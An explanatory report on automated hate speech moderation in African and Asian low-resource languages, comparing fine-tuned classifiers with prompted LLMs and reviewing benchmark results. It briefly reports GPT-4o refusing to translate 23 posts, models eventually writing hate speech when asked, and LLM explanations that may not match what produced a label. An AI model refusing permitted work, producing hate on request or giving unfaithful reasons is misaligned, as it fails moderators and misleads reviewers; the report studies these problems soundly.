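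The company next fine-tunes a multilingual encoder, a model that converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A popular choice is XLM-R, which Facebook's researchers trained on 100 languages. A small extra layer turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1, and training on the labelled posts adjusts the model until hateful posts score high and harmless ones low. The company then deletes posts that score above a threshold it chooses, such as 0.9. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, in every language studied, fully automatic removal of tweets would either delete many harmless ones or miss much of the hate, though the scores were useful for choosing what people should review first.

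A company had to pay for most of this again in each new language, so languages that brought in little advertising money came last. Outsiders could rarely fill the gap because Meta, X and Reddit had restricted researchers' access to posts, according to interviews by Shahid and colleagues. The encoder might not cover the language either. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025) counts eight African languages in XLM-R, including Amharic and Oromo but not Tigrinya.

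### Giving the rule to an LLM

An LLM generates text piece by piece, each time predicting what comes next. To use one as a moderator, a developer writes an instruction containing the rule, the post and the form the answer should take. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) tested five LLMs on Urdu posts using a very short instruction. It defined hate as targeting a person or group with hatred, distinguished this from ordinary rudeness, and limited the answer to one word: hate, offensive or normal. A platform's instruction would be much longer, with definitions, exceptions and perhaps some local background.

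Given the Tigrinya post about locusts, a good model should answer "hate". The developer can also ask the model for a reason, such as "compares an ethnic group to insects and sets a deadline for its removal". A reason helps a reviewer check the decision quickly and the company explain it to the post's author. But the model generates the reason in the same way as the label, so it can give a fluent justification for a misreading, and the stated reason may not be what produced the label.

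Developers commonly get a confidence score in one of two ways. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, so the developer can compare the probabilities of "hate" and "normal" and set a threshold as before. Or the developer can ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage, which is easier but tends to be a less accurate measure of how often the model is right.

Some models have a middle label between safe and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a model that labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe and names a category of harm. To find controversial examples, the team trained strict and lenient versions of the model and collected the texts on which they disagreed. A platform can treat controversial texts as unsafe in an emergency and as safe at other times. Meta did roughly the same with its thresholds in October 2023.

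#### Changing a rule in hours

Suppose that in October 2021 a company had wanted to stop people in Bahir Dar from publishing someone's address next to an accusation of helping the enemy. With a classifier, it would have had to find and label examples and then retrain the model, which could easily take weeks. With an LLM, it could have added two sentences to the instructions. In a crisis, this speed may be the most valuable feature of LLM moderation.

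A company can add an emergency rule only if its model accepts rules at the time of use. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "dynamic" and those whose developers fix the categories during training "static". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is dynamic, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 is static. Abdullahi and colleagues gave 15 models written rules and asked whether a chatbot's replies in 10 African languages had followed them. Eleven did better with the rule in English than with a machine translation of it into the language of the conversation. A company can therefore probably write its emergency rule once, in English. The language of the conversation still mattered, as Llama 3.3, the best performer with English rules, fell from an F1 of 0.99 on English conversations to 0.88 on African-language ones.

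A new rule also needs testing, because small changes in wording can have large effects. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, tried many instructions in eight languages and found that the best wording varied with the language and the model. Checking whether the new rule about addresses works in Amharic requires some labelled Amharic posts. A few hundred might be enough, but someone has to prepare them before the crisis or find Amharic speakers during it.

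### How ability transfers between languages

Multilingual models learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in text from many languages. This training doesn't require labels showing that the English word "locust" and the Amharic *anbeta* mean the same thing, but both words appear near words for crops, swarms and hunger. The two languages also share names, numbers and borrowed words, and some passages mix the two. As a result, training tends to give words with similar uses similar vectors, even across languages. A classifier trained on the vectors of labelled English examples of dehumanising comparisons can then catch one in Amharic without having seen a labelled Amharic post.

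Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a classifier on this idea. They translated the same sentences into 100 languages, averaged XLM-R's vectors for each language, and grouped the languages into eight clusters by similarity. They then fine-tuned XLM-R on labelled texts in only 13 languages, with at least one from each cluster. In one experiment, a version trained on Hindi scored an F1 of 0.84 on Assamese, against 0.85 for a version trained on Assamese. On Sindhi, the Hindi version did as well as one trained on Sindhi. Related languages helped most. On a group of Indian languages, the Hindi version scored 0.86 and a Chinese version scored 0.83.

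These results, which would make labels in low-resource languages nearly irrelevant, are unlikely to hold for real posts, because Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for both the training data and these tests. A translated threat still expresses what an English speaker would say, usually in tidy standard language. On a set of culturally specific examples that were not translated, the larger CREST model scored only 0.57. Hate that looks alike everywhere, such as comparisons to vermin and plain calls to kill, probably transfers best. Local forms of hate would then transfer worst, and those become common when people are trying to avoid moderation.

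### Where transfer weakens

The most basic problem is a shortage of training text. Hussen and colleagues found that the models they reviewed covered about 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages and only three of its 23 scripts in current use (Latin, Arabic and Ge'ez). They also complain that the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did not clearly document which languages those models support. A model trained on a little Tigrinya may handle news and religious texts tolerably, since those make up much of the Tigrinya online, but its training data may contain few of the insults that people use on Facebook.

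#### Tokens

Before processing a text, a model cuts it into tokens, pieces that each have an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary from strings of characters that are frequent in the training text. "Locust" might take one or two tokens. *Anbeta* has four characters in the Ge'ez script, and a computer stores each as three bytes. If the vocabulary has no entry for a character, many models use its bytes as tokens instead, so the word could take as many as 12 tokens.

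The extra tokens raise the cost, because providers charge by the token, but often only modestly. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 tokens in English and a post takes 40. If the same post takes 200 tokens in Tigrinya, the total rises from 1,040 to 1,200, or about 15%. Translating the rule into Tigrinya as well could make each decision five times as expensive, which is another reason to leave it in English.

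The loss of meaning is more serious. In Quechua, *rimanqakuma* ("they will definitely speak") combines a root for speaking with markers of the future and of emphasis. A vocabulary based on frequent strings can cut the word in the wrong places, leaving meaningless fragments. A Quechua specialist told Shahid and colleagues that performance improved significantly with a tokeniser that split words at the boundaries between their parts. Hashtags cause similar trouble. Protesters in Kenya used #TupataneTuesday, which joins a Swahili word meaning "let's meet each other" to the English "Tuesday", and software has to separate the two words before it can interpret the tag.

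A model can do poorly even on a language written in a familiar script. Bansal and Mishra found that CREST did worse on Icelandic than on other languages in Latin letters. They attribute this to Icelandic's complicated word endings, which lead the tokenizer to split words into many tokens.

#### Dialects and spelling

Models learn mostly from the standard form of a language. They detect harmful posts less well in Levantine Arabic, which includes the Palestinian dialect, than in better-represented varieties, according to research that Zhang and colleagues cite. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists Modern Standard Arabic as the only variety of Arabic among its classifier's languages, but people in Gaza mostly write to each other in dialect.

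Users also spell words in nonstandard ways. In Tamil, enthusiastic users stretch both *ama* ("yes") and *amma* ("mother") into *aammaa*. Because *amma* also appears in gendered slurs, software that tries to restore the standard spelling can pick the wrong word and miss the insult. Many Urdu and Hindi speakers type in Latin letters, with no agreed spelling. HaloGuard's developers told their translation models never to write Hindi this way, so the translated Hindi training data left out a very common form of the written language.

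Writing a language in Latin letters may sometimes help, however. In the Urdu tests, the five LLMs' labels for a text and its translation differed less when the original was in Latin letters. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest this is because such text shares more tokens with English, but they had only one suitable dataset for each type of text.

### Five ways to set up the system

A company that wants an LLM's help in a new language can choose among several designs, or combine them.

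| Method | Labelled posts needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | None to run, some hundreds to test | One LLM request per post | Misses slang and insults that were rare in training |
| Translation into English first | The same | An extra translation per post | Loses code words, dialect and sarcasm |
| Few-shot examples | A handful, or a larger pool to choose from | A longer instruction for every post | Results depend on the language and the examples |
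| Fine-tuning a small adapter | Thousands | Some computing time, then the cost of running the model | Goes out of date as slang changes |
| Large model labels data for a small one | None by hand, some hundreds to check | High at first, then very low per post | The small model copies the large one's mistakes |

#### Translating first

Models handle English best, so translating a post into English before judging it seems sensible, and it sometimes works. Dey and colleagues (2024) found that, for three South Asian languages, translation into English worked better than instructions in the original language.

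Kara-Isitt and colleagues asked each of their five LLMs to label about 4,500 Urdu posts twice, once in the original and once in the model's own English translation. The models changed between 16% and 32% of their labels, and the two small open models changed the most. They flagged between 2% and 10% of posts only in translation, so most changes were of other kinds, such as from "hate" to "offensive" or from "offensive" in Urdu to "normal" in English. These figures measure consistency and don't show which label was right. Newer models have since replaced all five, and they probably translate better.

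Translation quality made a large difference. On a subset of 125 posts, translating with an open model changed 19% to 25% of the labels, compared with 12% to 15% for Google Translate. GPT-4o also refused to translate 23 posts, which is a problem for moderation because the refused posts are likely to include some of the worst.

A model with a perfect dictionary would still misjudge some posts. In an invented example, two communities in a hill district are in a dispute over grazing land. Members of the first call the second "kettles" because many people in the second run tea stalls. Someone posts in the local language, "The kettles have whistled long enough. Let's take them off the stove before the rains."

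Suppose the language has one plural ending for people and another for things, and the writer put the ending for people on the word for "kettle". English has no such distinction, so the translation system produces "kettles". The classifier then receives a sentence about kitchenware and the weather, with no group, insult or threat in it. It labels the sentence "normal", probably with high confidence, and a reviewer who sees only the English would agree. Telling the translator to preserve the tone exactly, as Kara-Isitt and colleagues did, would make no difference, because the plural ending carried the lost meaning.

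Facebook's translation tool made a cruder mistake in Myanmar, where it turned a call to kill into a sentence about a rainbow. A better translator would have fixed that mistake, but it would choose the same noun here because the noun is correct. A correct translation could also lose the hostile meaning of *madoadoa*, a Swahili word for "spots" that Kenyans used to stir up violence around the 2007–08 election.

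An LLM that receives the original post has a slightly better chance, because it can recognize that "kettles" refers to people. It would still need to know which people, and the developer could explain the nickname in the instruction if someone has told the company about it. The system would then have to distinguish threats that use the nickname from posts about actual kettles, such as advertisements for tea stalls.

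Translation can distort more than code words. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that translation into English turned Arabic dialect and political references into neutral phrases and made Bengali sarcasm look harmless. Automatic measures of translation quality may miss these errors because, as *From Words to Worlds* (2026) points out, they mostly reward overall similarity.

One compromise is to classify both versions of a post and refer it to a human reviewer when the labels differ. This would have sent between a sixth and a third of the Urdu posts to reviewers. The share would be lower in an ordinary feed, where most posts are plainly harmless, but the referrals could still overwhelm a small team.

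#### Adding examples

A few labelled posts in the instruction can show the model what a rule means in practice. Ghorbanpour and colleagues took examples from existing datasets and found that adding them usually helped, though on real French and Arabic posts the best score came without examples. Examples seem particularly useful for local insults, since a moderator who learns of a new one can add two posts that use it to the instruction within hours.

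In the same experiments, the older method, a fine-tuned encoder, outperformed the LLMs once it had roughly 100 to 200 training examples in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. The LLMs were small, and the best current ones would probably stay ahead until the encoder had more examples. But a company that can pay for a thousand good labels in a language should at least try both methods.

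#### Fine-tuning with small adapters

Fine-tuning a whole LLM takes a lot of computing resources because it has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps them fixed and trains a small add-on. Many of these parameters are in large tables. For a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers, LoRA trains two smaller tables, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096), which together have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Multiplying B by A gives a table the size of W, and the model uses W + sBA instead of W, where s is a fixed scaling factor.

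Zubair, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, applied LoRA to Urdu written in Latin letters, training about 7 million parameters in models with up to 8 billion. The best F1 was 0.56 before training and 0.94 after. The 0.56 baseline was probably too low. One untrained model had an accuracy of 18% in a dataset where 18% of comments were toxic, so it seems to have called almost everything toxic. An untrained LLM given a proper written rule might have done much better. Still, 0.94 is a high score for text without standard spelling.

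LoRA saves computing power but does little about the shortage of labels. Zubair and colleagues had 72,771 labelled comments and trained on 60% of them, about 44,000. That is more than three times the size of the Tigrinya abuse dataset in Gaim and Park's survey. An adapter also learns the insults in use when its training data was collected, so a company needs new labels as insults change during a war.

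#### Letting a large model do the labelling

A company that can't afford to run a large LLM on every post can use it once, to label a training set for a small model. The Qwen Team did this for part of Qwen3Guard's data. They combined labels from several large Qwen models by vote, and the results had an F1 above 0.9 against a small sample of human labels. They then used a translation model to translate the data into 15 more languages.

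The method is cheap and quick to extend, but the small model learns the large model's mistakes. If the large model takes the word "kettles" literally, it will label hundreds of posts that use it as harmless and teach the small model to ignore them. A check on English samples would not reveal the error.

### Which languages the current safety classifiers cover

Several of the multilingual safety classifiers from 2025 and 2026 rely on translated training data. Their developers built most of them to screen chatbot requests and answers. Qwen3Guard, for instance, puts hate speech in a broad category of "unethical acts" along with insults and some misinformation. A platform could run these models on posts, but their scores on chatbot requests are weak evidence of how accurately they would moderate posts. Zhang and colleagues tested several existing models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, on their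 Arabic, French and Swahili posts and found that they missed much of the abuse.

The number of languages a developer claims can also be much larger than the number in the training data or the tests.

| Classifier | Languages claimed | Labelled training data | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST (2025) | 100 | 13 languages, including Arabic, Swahili, Hindi and Tamil | Six main benchmarks, with translations into 11 low-resource languages, including Hausa, Pashto and Sinhala |
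| Qwen3Guard (2025) | 119 | Nearly half Chinese and English, about 6% outside the 13 main languages | English, Chinese and about 40 languages on one multilingual benchmark |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (2026) | 46 besides English | 37% English, 8% from seven African languages | Seven English benchmarks and some multilingual ones |

Older models covered fewer languages. Bansal and Mishra report that Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages and PolyGuard supports 17. Abdullahi and colleagues note that none of the multilingual classifiers they tested had been trained specifically on African languages.

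HaloGuard's list includes Amharic, Somali, Burmese, Hausa and Swahili, but not Tigrinya or Oromo. CREST's claimed coverage includes Amharic, Oromo and Burmese because XLM-R was trained on some text in them, but CREST had no labelled examples in any of the three, and its main tests on 11 low-resource languages included none of them. Of the languages at the centre of the Ethiopian war, Amharic has labelled examples only in HaloGuard, any ability to classify Oromo would have to transfer from other languages, and Tigrinya is missing from both HaloGuard's list and XLM-R's.

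Astroware AI reports that in an early version of its HaloGuard model, it translated only the harmful training examples into other languages. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The developers fixed this by translating matching harmless examples too. A platform that made the same mistake during a war could delete ordinary posts from people writing in a non-Latin local script.

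The developers also had trouble checking translation quality. One translation model got stuck in repetitive loops in over 27% of its Yoruba output. Another responded to a harmful text with a refusal in Swahili, which an English-language filter missed. For most languages, a second LLM checked that each harmful example kept its meaning in translation. In an Amharic trial, this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review had found accurate. The developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and similar languages, keeping only the filters for refusals and repetition. A harmful Amharic sentence that had lost its meaning in translation could therefore enter the training data still labeled "harmful".

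## Measured accuracy in African and Asian languages

Checking a moderation decision about an Amharic post requires someone who speaks Amharic. Since 2025, several research teams have tested LLMs on thousands of posts labeled by native speakers of African and Southeast Asian languages. In most of these tests, small classifiers fine-tuned on local examples beat the LLMs. But most of those LLMs are now obsolete, and two studies of the same model in the same three Ethiopian languages got such different results that they can't both be good measures of its ability.

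F1 scores in these studies run from 0 to 100, so 67 means the same as 0.67.

### Tweets in 15 African languages

The broadest test is *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), which collected tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages. Trained native speakers labelled each tweet hateful, abusive or neutral, with "abusive" meaning that it insulted or offended without attacking a group. For hateful tweets, they also recorded the grounds of the attack: ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or "other". At least three people judged nearly every tweet, and the majority decided the label. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.63 for Amharic and Oromo but only 0.46 for Tigrinya.

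Twitter could filter by language for only two of the 15 languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team mostly searched for keywords such as slurs, insults and controversial topics. They asked native speakers for keywords, and social media influencers asked their followers for more. Keyword searches produce a dataset with a far higher share of hateful tweets than an ordinary feed. About 58% of the Tigrinya tweets are hateful.

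Muhammad and colleagues ran GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, with five differently worded instructions, each defining the three classes, and averaged the scores. For comparison, they fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L, a multilingual encoder with extra training on African languages, on about 62,000 labelled tweets from all 15 languages together, including roughly 3,500 each in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. The table gives macro F1 for eight of the languages.

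| Language | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 20 examples | Fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 45.8 | 59.6 | 77.6 |
| Amharic | 61.8 | 68.1 | 75.3 |
| Oromo | 60.0 | 72.3 | 77.6 |
| Somali | 63.4 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Hausa | 56.9 | 58.3 | 82.2 |
| Swahili | 73.7 | 84.6 | 91.2 |
| Yoruba | 75.2 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| Algerian Arabic | 73.8 | 78.7 | 63.3 |

The fine-tuned encoder scored highest in 13 of the 15 languages. Its lead over GPT-4o with 20 examples was 18 points in Tigrinya and 24 in Hausa, but only 7 in Amharic and 5 in Oromo. Examples raised GPT-4o's average over the 15 languages from 63 to 72, and most of that gain came from the first five examples. Open models, which a company could run on its own machines, did much worse. The two best, Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion), averaged 59 and 57 with 20 examples.

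#### Where GPT-4o won

GPT-4o beat the encoder by 15 points in Algerian Arabic, where the encoder had only 716 training tweets. The gap was just as large on the hateful class alone, where GPT-4o scored 71 and the encoder 56. An encoder trained only on the Algerian tweets scored 27. The Algerian set seems to have contained 162 hateful tweets, and the team kept at least 100 of each class for testing, which left at most about 60 for training. Yoruba had a similar shortage, with 150 hateful tweets in total, and on that class the encoder scored 12 and GPT-4o 53.

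LLMs do not always outperform encoders where labels are scarce. Zulu had just as few hateful tweets (147), but the encoder beat GPT-4o on the hateful class by 80 to 68. Nearly all the hateful Zulu tweets attack people's ethnicity. If they rely on a handful of slurs for foreigners, a few dozen examples may have been enough for the encoder to learn them, especially with tweets in 14 other languages to help.

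#### What the Tigrinya labels reward

In AfriHate, about three-quarters of the grounds recorded for hateful Tigrinya tweets are political. Meta's list of protected characteristics doesn't include political affiliation, and neither do most platforms' rules. AfriHate tested GPT-4o with two definitions of hate speech, one of them from the United Nations, which lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender and "other identity factor". A classifier fine-tuned on AfriHate learns to flag attacks on a party's supporters because the labellers flagged them. An LLM that applied the UN's definition strictly would not flag many of those tweets, which would lower its score.

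Part of GPT-4o's poor Tigrinya score may come from a disagreement over what counts as hate. It is hard to say how large a part, because politics and ethnicity overlap in Ethiopia and an attack on the TPLF is often an attack on Tigrayans. A platform that fine-tuned a classifier on these labels would have to decide whether to enforce the labellers' rule or its own. Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models built on their data for automatic removal, and want a native or near-native speaker involved in the decisions.

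### Comments on Ethiopian videos

Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, got far worse results from GPT-4o. They collected YouTube and TikTok comments on videos by Ethiopian public figures who are frequent targets of abuse, which is closer to what appeared under the posts about Meareg Amare than a keyword sample of tweets is. In their scheme, hate speech has a protected target such as an ethnic group, a type such as an insult or a threat, and a "nature" such as a slur or irony. They tested each model on 1,000 comments per language, half of them hateful, with six worked examples in the instruction. GPT-4o's results were:

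| Comments in | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 56 | 8 | 15 | 51 |
| Amharic | 51 | 21 | 30 | 50 |
| Tigrinya | 46 | 32 | 38 | 47 |
| English mixed with these languages | 66 | 15 | 24 | 54 |
| English | 89 | 86 | 88 | 88 |

GPT-4o found 40 of the 500 hateful comments in Oromo, compared with 432 in English. In Amharic, its precision was as poor as its recall. It flagged about 210 Amharic comments, of which 107 were hateful. Half the comments in the set were hateful, so flagging at random would have been about as accurate. The model seems to have been almost unable to distinguish hateful Amharic comments from the rest, since an overcautious model would have flagged few comments but been mostly right.

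#### Why the best Amharic score is no achievement

Mistral-7B, a small open model, had the highest F1 in Amharic, 67.3. Its recall was 100% and its precision 50.7%, which means it flagged all 500 hateful comments and about 486 of the 500 harmless ones.

A program that flagged every comment would also have a recall of 100%, and its precision would be 50% because half the comments are hateful. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.50 × 1.00 / (0.50 + 1.00), or 66.7. Mistral's F1 is 0.6 points higher, entirely because of the 14 comments. Mistral also had the highest F1 of any model in Tigrinya and Oromo, at 65.7 and 63.9, but flagging everything would have scored higher in both languages. Ibrahim and colleagues nonetheless describe Mistral as the most consistently effective model, although a platform that relied on it would delete nearly every Amharic comment.

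The largest Llama 3 model found one of the 500 hateful Tigrinya comments but 98% of the hateful English ones. Ibrahim and colleagues had stored the model's parameters at lower precision so that it would fit on their machines, and they blame this compression for its poor performance in Ethiopian languages. That is plausible, but they didn't test the uncompressed model, so the results don't establish it.

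#### Mixing languages

Many Ethiopians mix English with a local language, most often Amharic, in the same comment. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 88 on English-only comments to 24 on these code-mixed ones, and its recall fell from 86% to 15%. Every other model also did worse on code-mixed comments. The English words may not help a model if the insult is in Amharic. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that some users mix languages to evade moderation. If so, the method seems to work well, though most of the mixing is probably ordinary bilingual habit.

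#### Problems with the study

The results table contains errors. DeepSeek-7B and a mid-sized Llama 3 model have identical scores, to two decimal places, in both Tigrinya and English. Each model's Oromo scores are also identical to the other's Amharic scores. Two different models would not match like this by chance, so at least one set of figures must be a copying mistake. The best English F1 is GPT-4o's in the text but Qwen-14B's in the table. The table also lists GPT-4o's Oromo F1 as 15.2, but its listed precision and recall give 14.0.

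There are also doubts about the labels. The study reports only 422 hateful comments among those annotated in Tigrinya, yet the test needed 500. Most comments had only one annotator each. The agreement figures come from the same annotators' earlier work. They range from 0.32 to 0.46 for pairs of Amharic annotators, though a pair counted as agreeing only if they matched on target, type and nature. There are no agreement figures for Oromo or Tigrinya.

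Some scores are also too low for chance to explain. Qwen-7B judged 36.5% of the 1,000 Tigrinya comments correctly. Random guessing would get about 50% right and would almost never score that low on so many comments. Something in the comments, the labels or the processing must have steered the model towards wrong answers. Perhaps the harmless comments contained more strong language than the hateful ones.

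Ibrahim and colleagues also found that all five models they asked to write hate speech about particular groups eventually did so.

### Why the two studies disagree about GPT-4o

Both studies report F1 on the hateful class alone, which is the fairest comparison. With 20 examples, GPT-4o scored 68 in Amharic, 73 in Oromo and 64 in Tigrinya on AfriHate. On the Ethiopian comments it scored 30, 15 and 38, respectively.

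The number of examples in the prompt explains little of this difference. Ibrahim and colleagues gave GPT-4o between zero and six examples on a sample of 150 Amharic comments, and its F1 never rose above 31. On AfriHate, GPT-4o scored a macro F1 of 62 in Amharic with no examples.

The material probably matters more. Muhammad and colleagues collected most of their tweets by searching for slurs and insults, so many of the hateful ones contain obviously offensive words. Comments on videos are often replies to something the speaker said, and may be impossible to interpret without it. The task differed too. In AfriHate, a model can label a crude insult that attacks no group "abusive", while in the Ethiopian study it must label the same insult "hate" or "no hate", depending on a single line in the definition.

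AfriHate's scores also overstate accuracy, for the same reason as Mistral's. Since 58% of the Tigrinya tweets are hateful, a program that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 73 on the hateful class, if the test tweets have the same mix as the rest. GPT-4o scored only 64. In Amharic and Oromo, where about 45% of tweets are hateful, flagging everything would score about 62, which GPT-4o beat by 5 points in Amharic and 10 in Oromo. The fine-tuned encoder scored 78 in Amharic, 80 in Oromo and 85 in Tigrinya. GPT-4o could tell the three classes apart to some extent, or its macro F1 would have been far lower, but it was weak at picking out hate in Tigrinya even in AfriHate, where its results look good.

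AfriHate deserves more weight than the Ethiopian study because several people labelled each tweet and the team measured the labellers' agreement in every language. One of its tables has a duplicated row, giving a fine-tuned encoder identical scores in Igbo and Swahili, but none of the figures for GPT-4o or the Ethiopian languages are duplicated. The Ethiopian study is better evidence that GPT-4o could fail almost completely on some real comments than of how often it would.

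### Abusive comments in Tigrinya

A third test helps settle the question for Tigrinya. For *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025), nine native speakers labelled 13,717 YouTube comments as abusive or not. This is the abuse dataset in Gaim and Park's survey. Abuse here is a broader category than hate speech, and the labellers agreed on it more easily, with an agreement score of 0.76. Two experts resolved the labellers' disagreements in the test set of 900 comments, half of them abusive.

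About 64% of the Tigrinya comments the team collected contained Latin letters, with spellings users improvise. A model limited to the Ge'ez script would miss most of what people write. The labelled set is 70% Ge'ez and 30% Latin or mixed.

| Model | F1, no examples | F1, a few examples | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 72.1 | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 59.2 | 79.3 | |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 61.1 | 49.3 | |
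| XLM-R | | | 81.1 |
| AfroXLMR-76L | | | 85.2 |
| TiRoBERTa | | | 86.7 |

TiRoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter encoder trained only on Tigrinya text, is small enough to run cheaply on an ordinary server. After fine-tuning on about 12,000 labelled comments, it beat both commercial models. XLM-R, whose original training data included no Tigrinya, also beat them after fine-tuning on the same comments.

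GPT-4o's score of 71 on these comments suggests that it understood a fair amount of Tigrinya, including text from YouTube. The near-random results on the Ethiopian comments therefore seem to reflect that test more than the language, although recognizing abuse is easier than deciding whether it attacks a protected group.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained 20 points from a few examples. It probably learned where these labellers drew the line between rudeness and abuse, since so few examples can't have taught it much Tigrinya. Scores also rose when Gaim and colleagues added the video's title and a short machine-written description of what it showed. Without examples, GPT-4o went from 71 to 75 and Claude from 59 to 72. The title alone did not help TiRoBERTa on this task. Small open LLMs did much worse. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, labelled 97% of comments abusive without examples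 and gave invalid answers for more than 61% of them when given some.

### Southeast Asian languages

Functional tests show which kinds of sentence a model gets wrong, which scores on real posts don't. Each test uses short sentences to check a single skill, such as recognizing a threat or a slur. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapts an English set of such tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Translators, mostly working from LLM drafts, produced 655 sentence templates per language, each with a gap for the name of a group. Local experts chose the groups and common slurs. Three native speakers per language then checked the finished sentences, and the team kept 13,579 on which all three agreed. Hate speech here means abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it.

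The newest systems in this study were o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that works through a problem before answering, and a version of Google's Gemini. The team also fine-tuned nine open models, including Google's Gemma, on social media posts from older datasets, using about 5,000 posts in each of the four languages.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
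| Gemini | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| Gemma | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 81.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 88.7 |

The fine-tuned Gemma scored slightly higher than o3 in Thai and Vietnamese but stayed behind in Indonesian and Tagalog. Fine-tuning lowered a small Mistral model's score in Indonesian by 10 points, which Ng and colleagues attributed to the Indonesian training posts, only 29% of which were hateful. On a related set of tests made for Singapore, o3 also scored 86 in Tamil, one of the languages of Sri Lanka's civil war.

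Before fine-tuning, the models did well on open threats, slurs and hateful profanity. They did worst on sentences that quote or refer to hate in order to condemn it, and they often misclassified negated hate, where a sentence denies the hateful statement it contains. Both kinds contain the same words as hate speech, so a model that relies on those words gets them wrong. Fine-tuning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. In a war, a moderation system that made this mistake would delete testimony like the villager's.

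These scores probably overstate the models' accuracy. The sentences are short, unambiguous and adapted from English templates, and the team deliberately left out code-mixing, which is common in the region. The four languages do not include Burmese, and all of them have far more text online than Tigrinya does.

### Prompted LLMs or small fine-tuned models

In most of the tests, a small model fine-tuned on thousands of local labels beats a prompted LLM of GPT-4o's generation. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency across a much wider range of African-language tasks, from translation to hate speech detection (tested with AfriHate). The LLMs often had lower averages than the fine-tuned models, even though the paper reported each LLM's best result from several instructions.

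Results for Urdu written in Latin letters follow the same pattern. Zubair and colleagues raised a small model's F1 from 56 to 94 by fine-tuning it with LoRA. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) used the same comments but tried to improve the prompt instead. Adding a few examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 56 to 67, which is 27 points below the fine-tuned result.

Unlabelled text can also help a small model. In *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) further trained AfroXLMR, an earlier model related to the AfriHate encoder, on 3.6 million sentences from X and news sites in 14 African languages. After fine-tuning on AfriHate, the model scored 78.6 in Amharic, up from 73.5 without the extra text, and 74.1 in Oromo, up from 67.2. The paper reports GPT-4o scores of 56.0 and 53.5 on the same dataset.

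Those GPT-4o figures are well below what Muhammad and colleagues got from the same model on the same dataset. In Oromo, they got 60 without examples and 72 with 20. The instructions and examples must account for most of the difference, so no single number is "GPT-4o's accuracy in Oromo". Scores for fine-tuned models vary at least as much. In Tigrinya, AfroXLMR scored 74.5 when Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned it and 50.2 when Belay and colleagues did, before they added any text. The lower score is worse than GPT-4o's with 20 examples. A company that fine-tuned a classifier carelessly could easily get worse results than it would by giving an LLM good instructions.

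The comparison is also somewhat unfair to LLMs. A fine-tuned classifier learns from posts that were collected with the same keywords as the test posts and labelled by the same people, so it learns those labellers' habits as well as the language. An LLM has only a written definition and perhaps a few examples. The classifier's advantage would shrink on a platform that collected its posts differently, or when a war produced new insults. None of these studies trained a classifier on posts from before a conflict and tested it on posts from during one, the test that would matter most for moderation.

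The small models' lead in Tigrinya is too large to dismiss. TiRoBERTa led the best LLM given examples by 7 points, and AfroXLMR-76L led by 18 on AfriHate. A platform that wanted a usable Tigrinya classifier in 2025 would have done better to pay for 3,500 careful labels than to rely on GPT-4o. Where it had fewer than about 100 hateful examples, as in Algerian Arabic, the LLM was usually the better choice.

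### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Research on low-resource languages lags behind model releases by a year or more. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* appeared in November 2026 and tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B, the newest from 2024. The table lists the strongest LLM in each study of hate or abuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all the commercial models in it.

| Study | Languages | Strongest LLM tested | Released |
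|---|---|---|---|
| Muhammad and colleagues | 15 African languages | GPT-4o | May 2024 |
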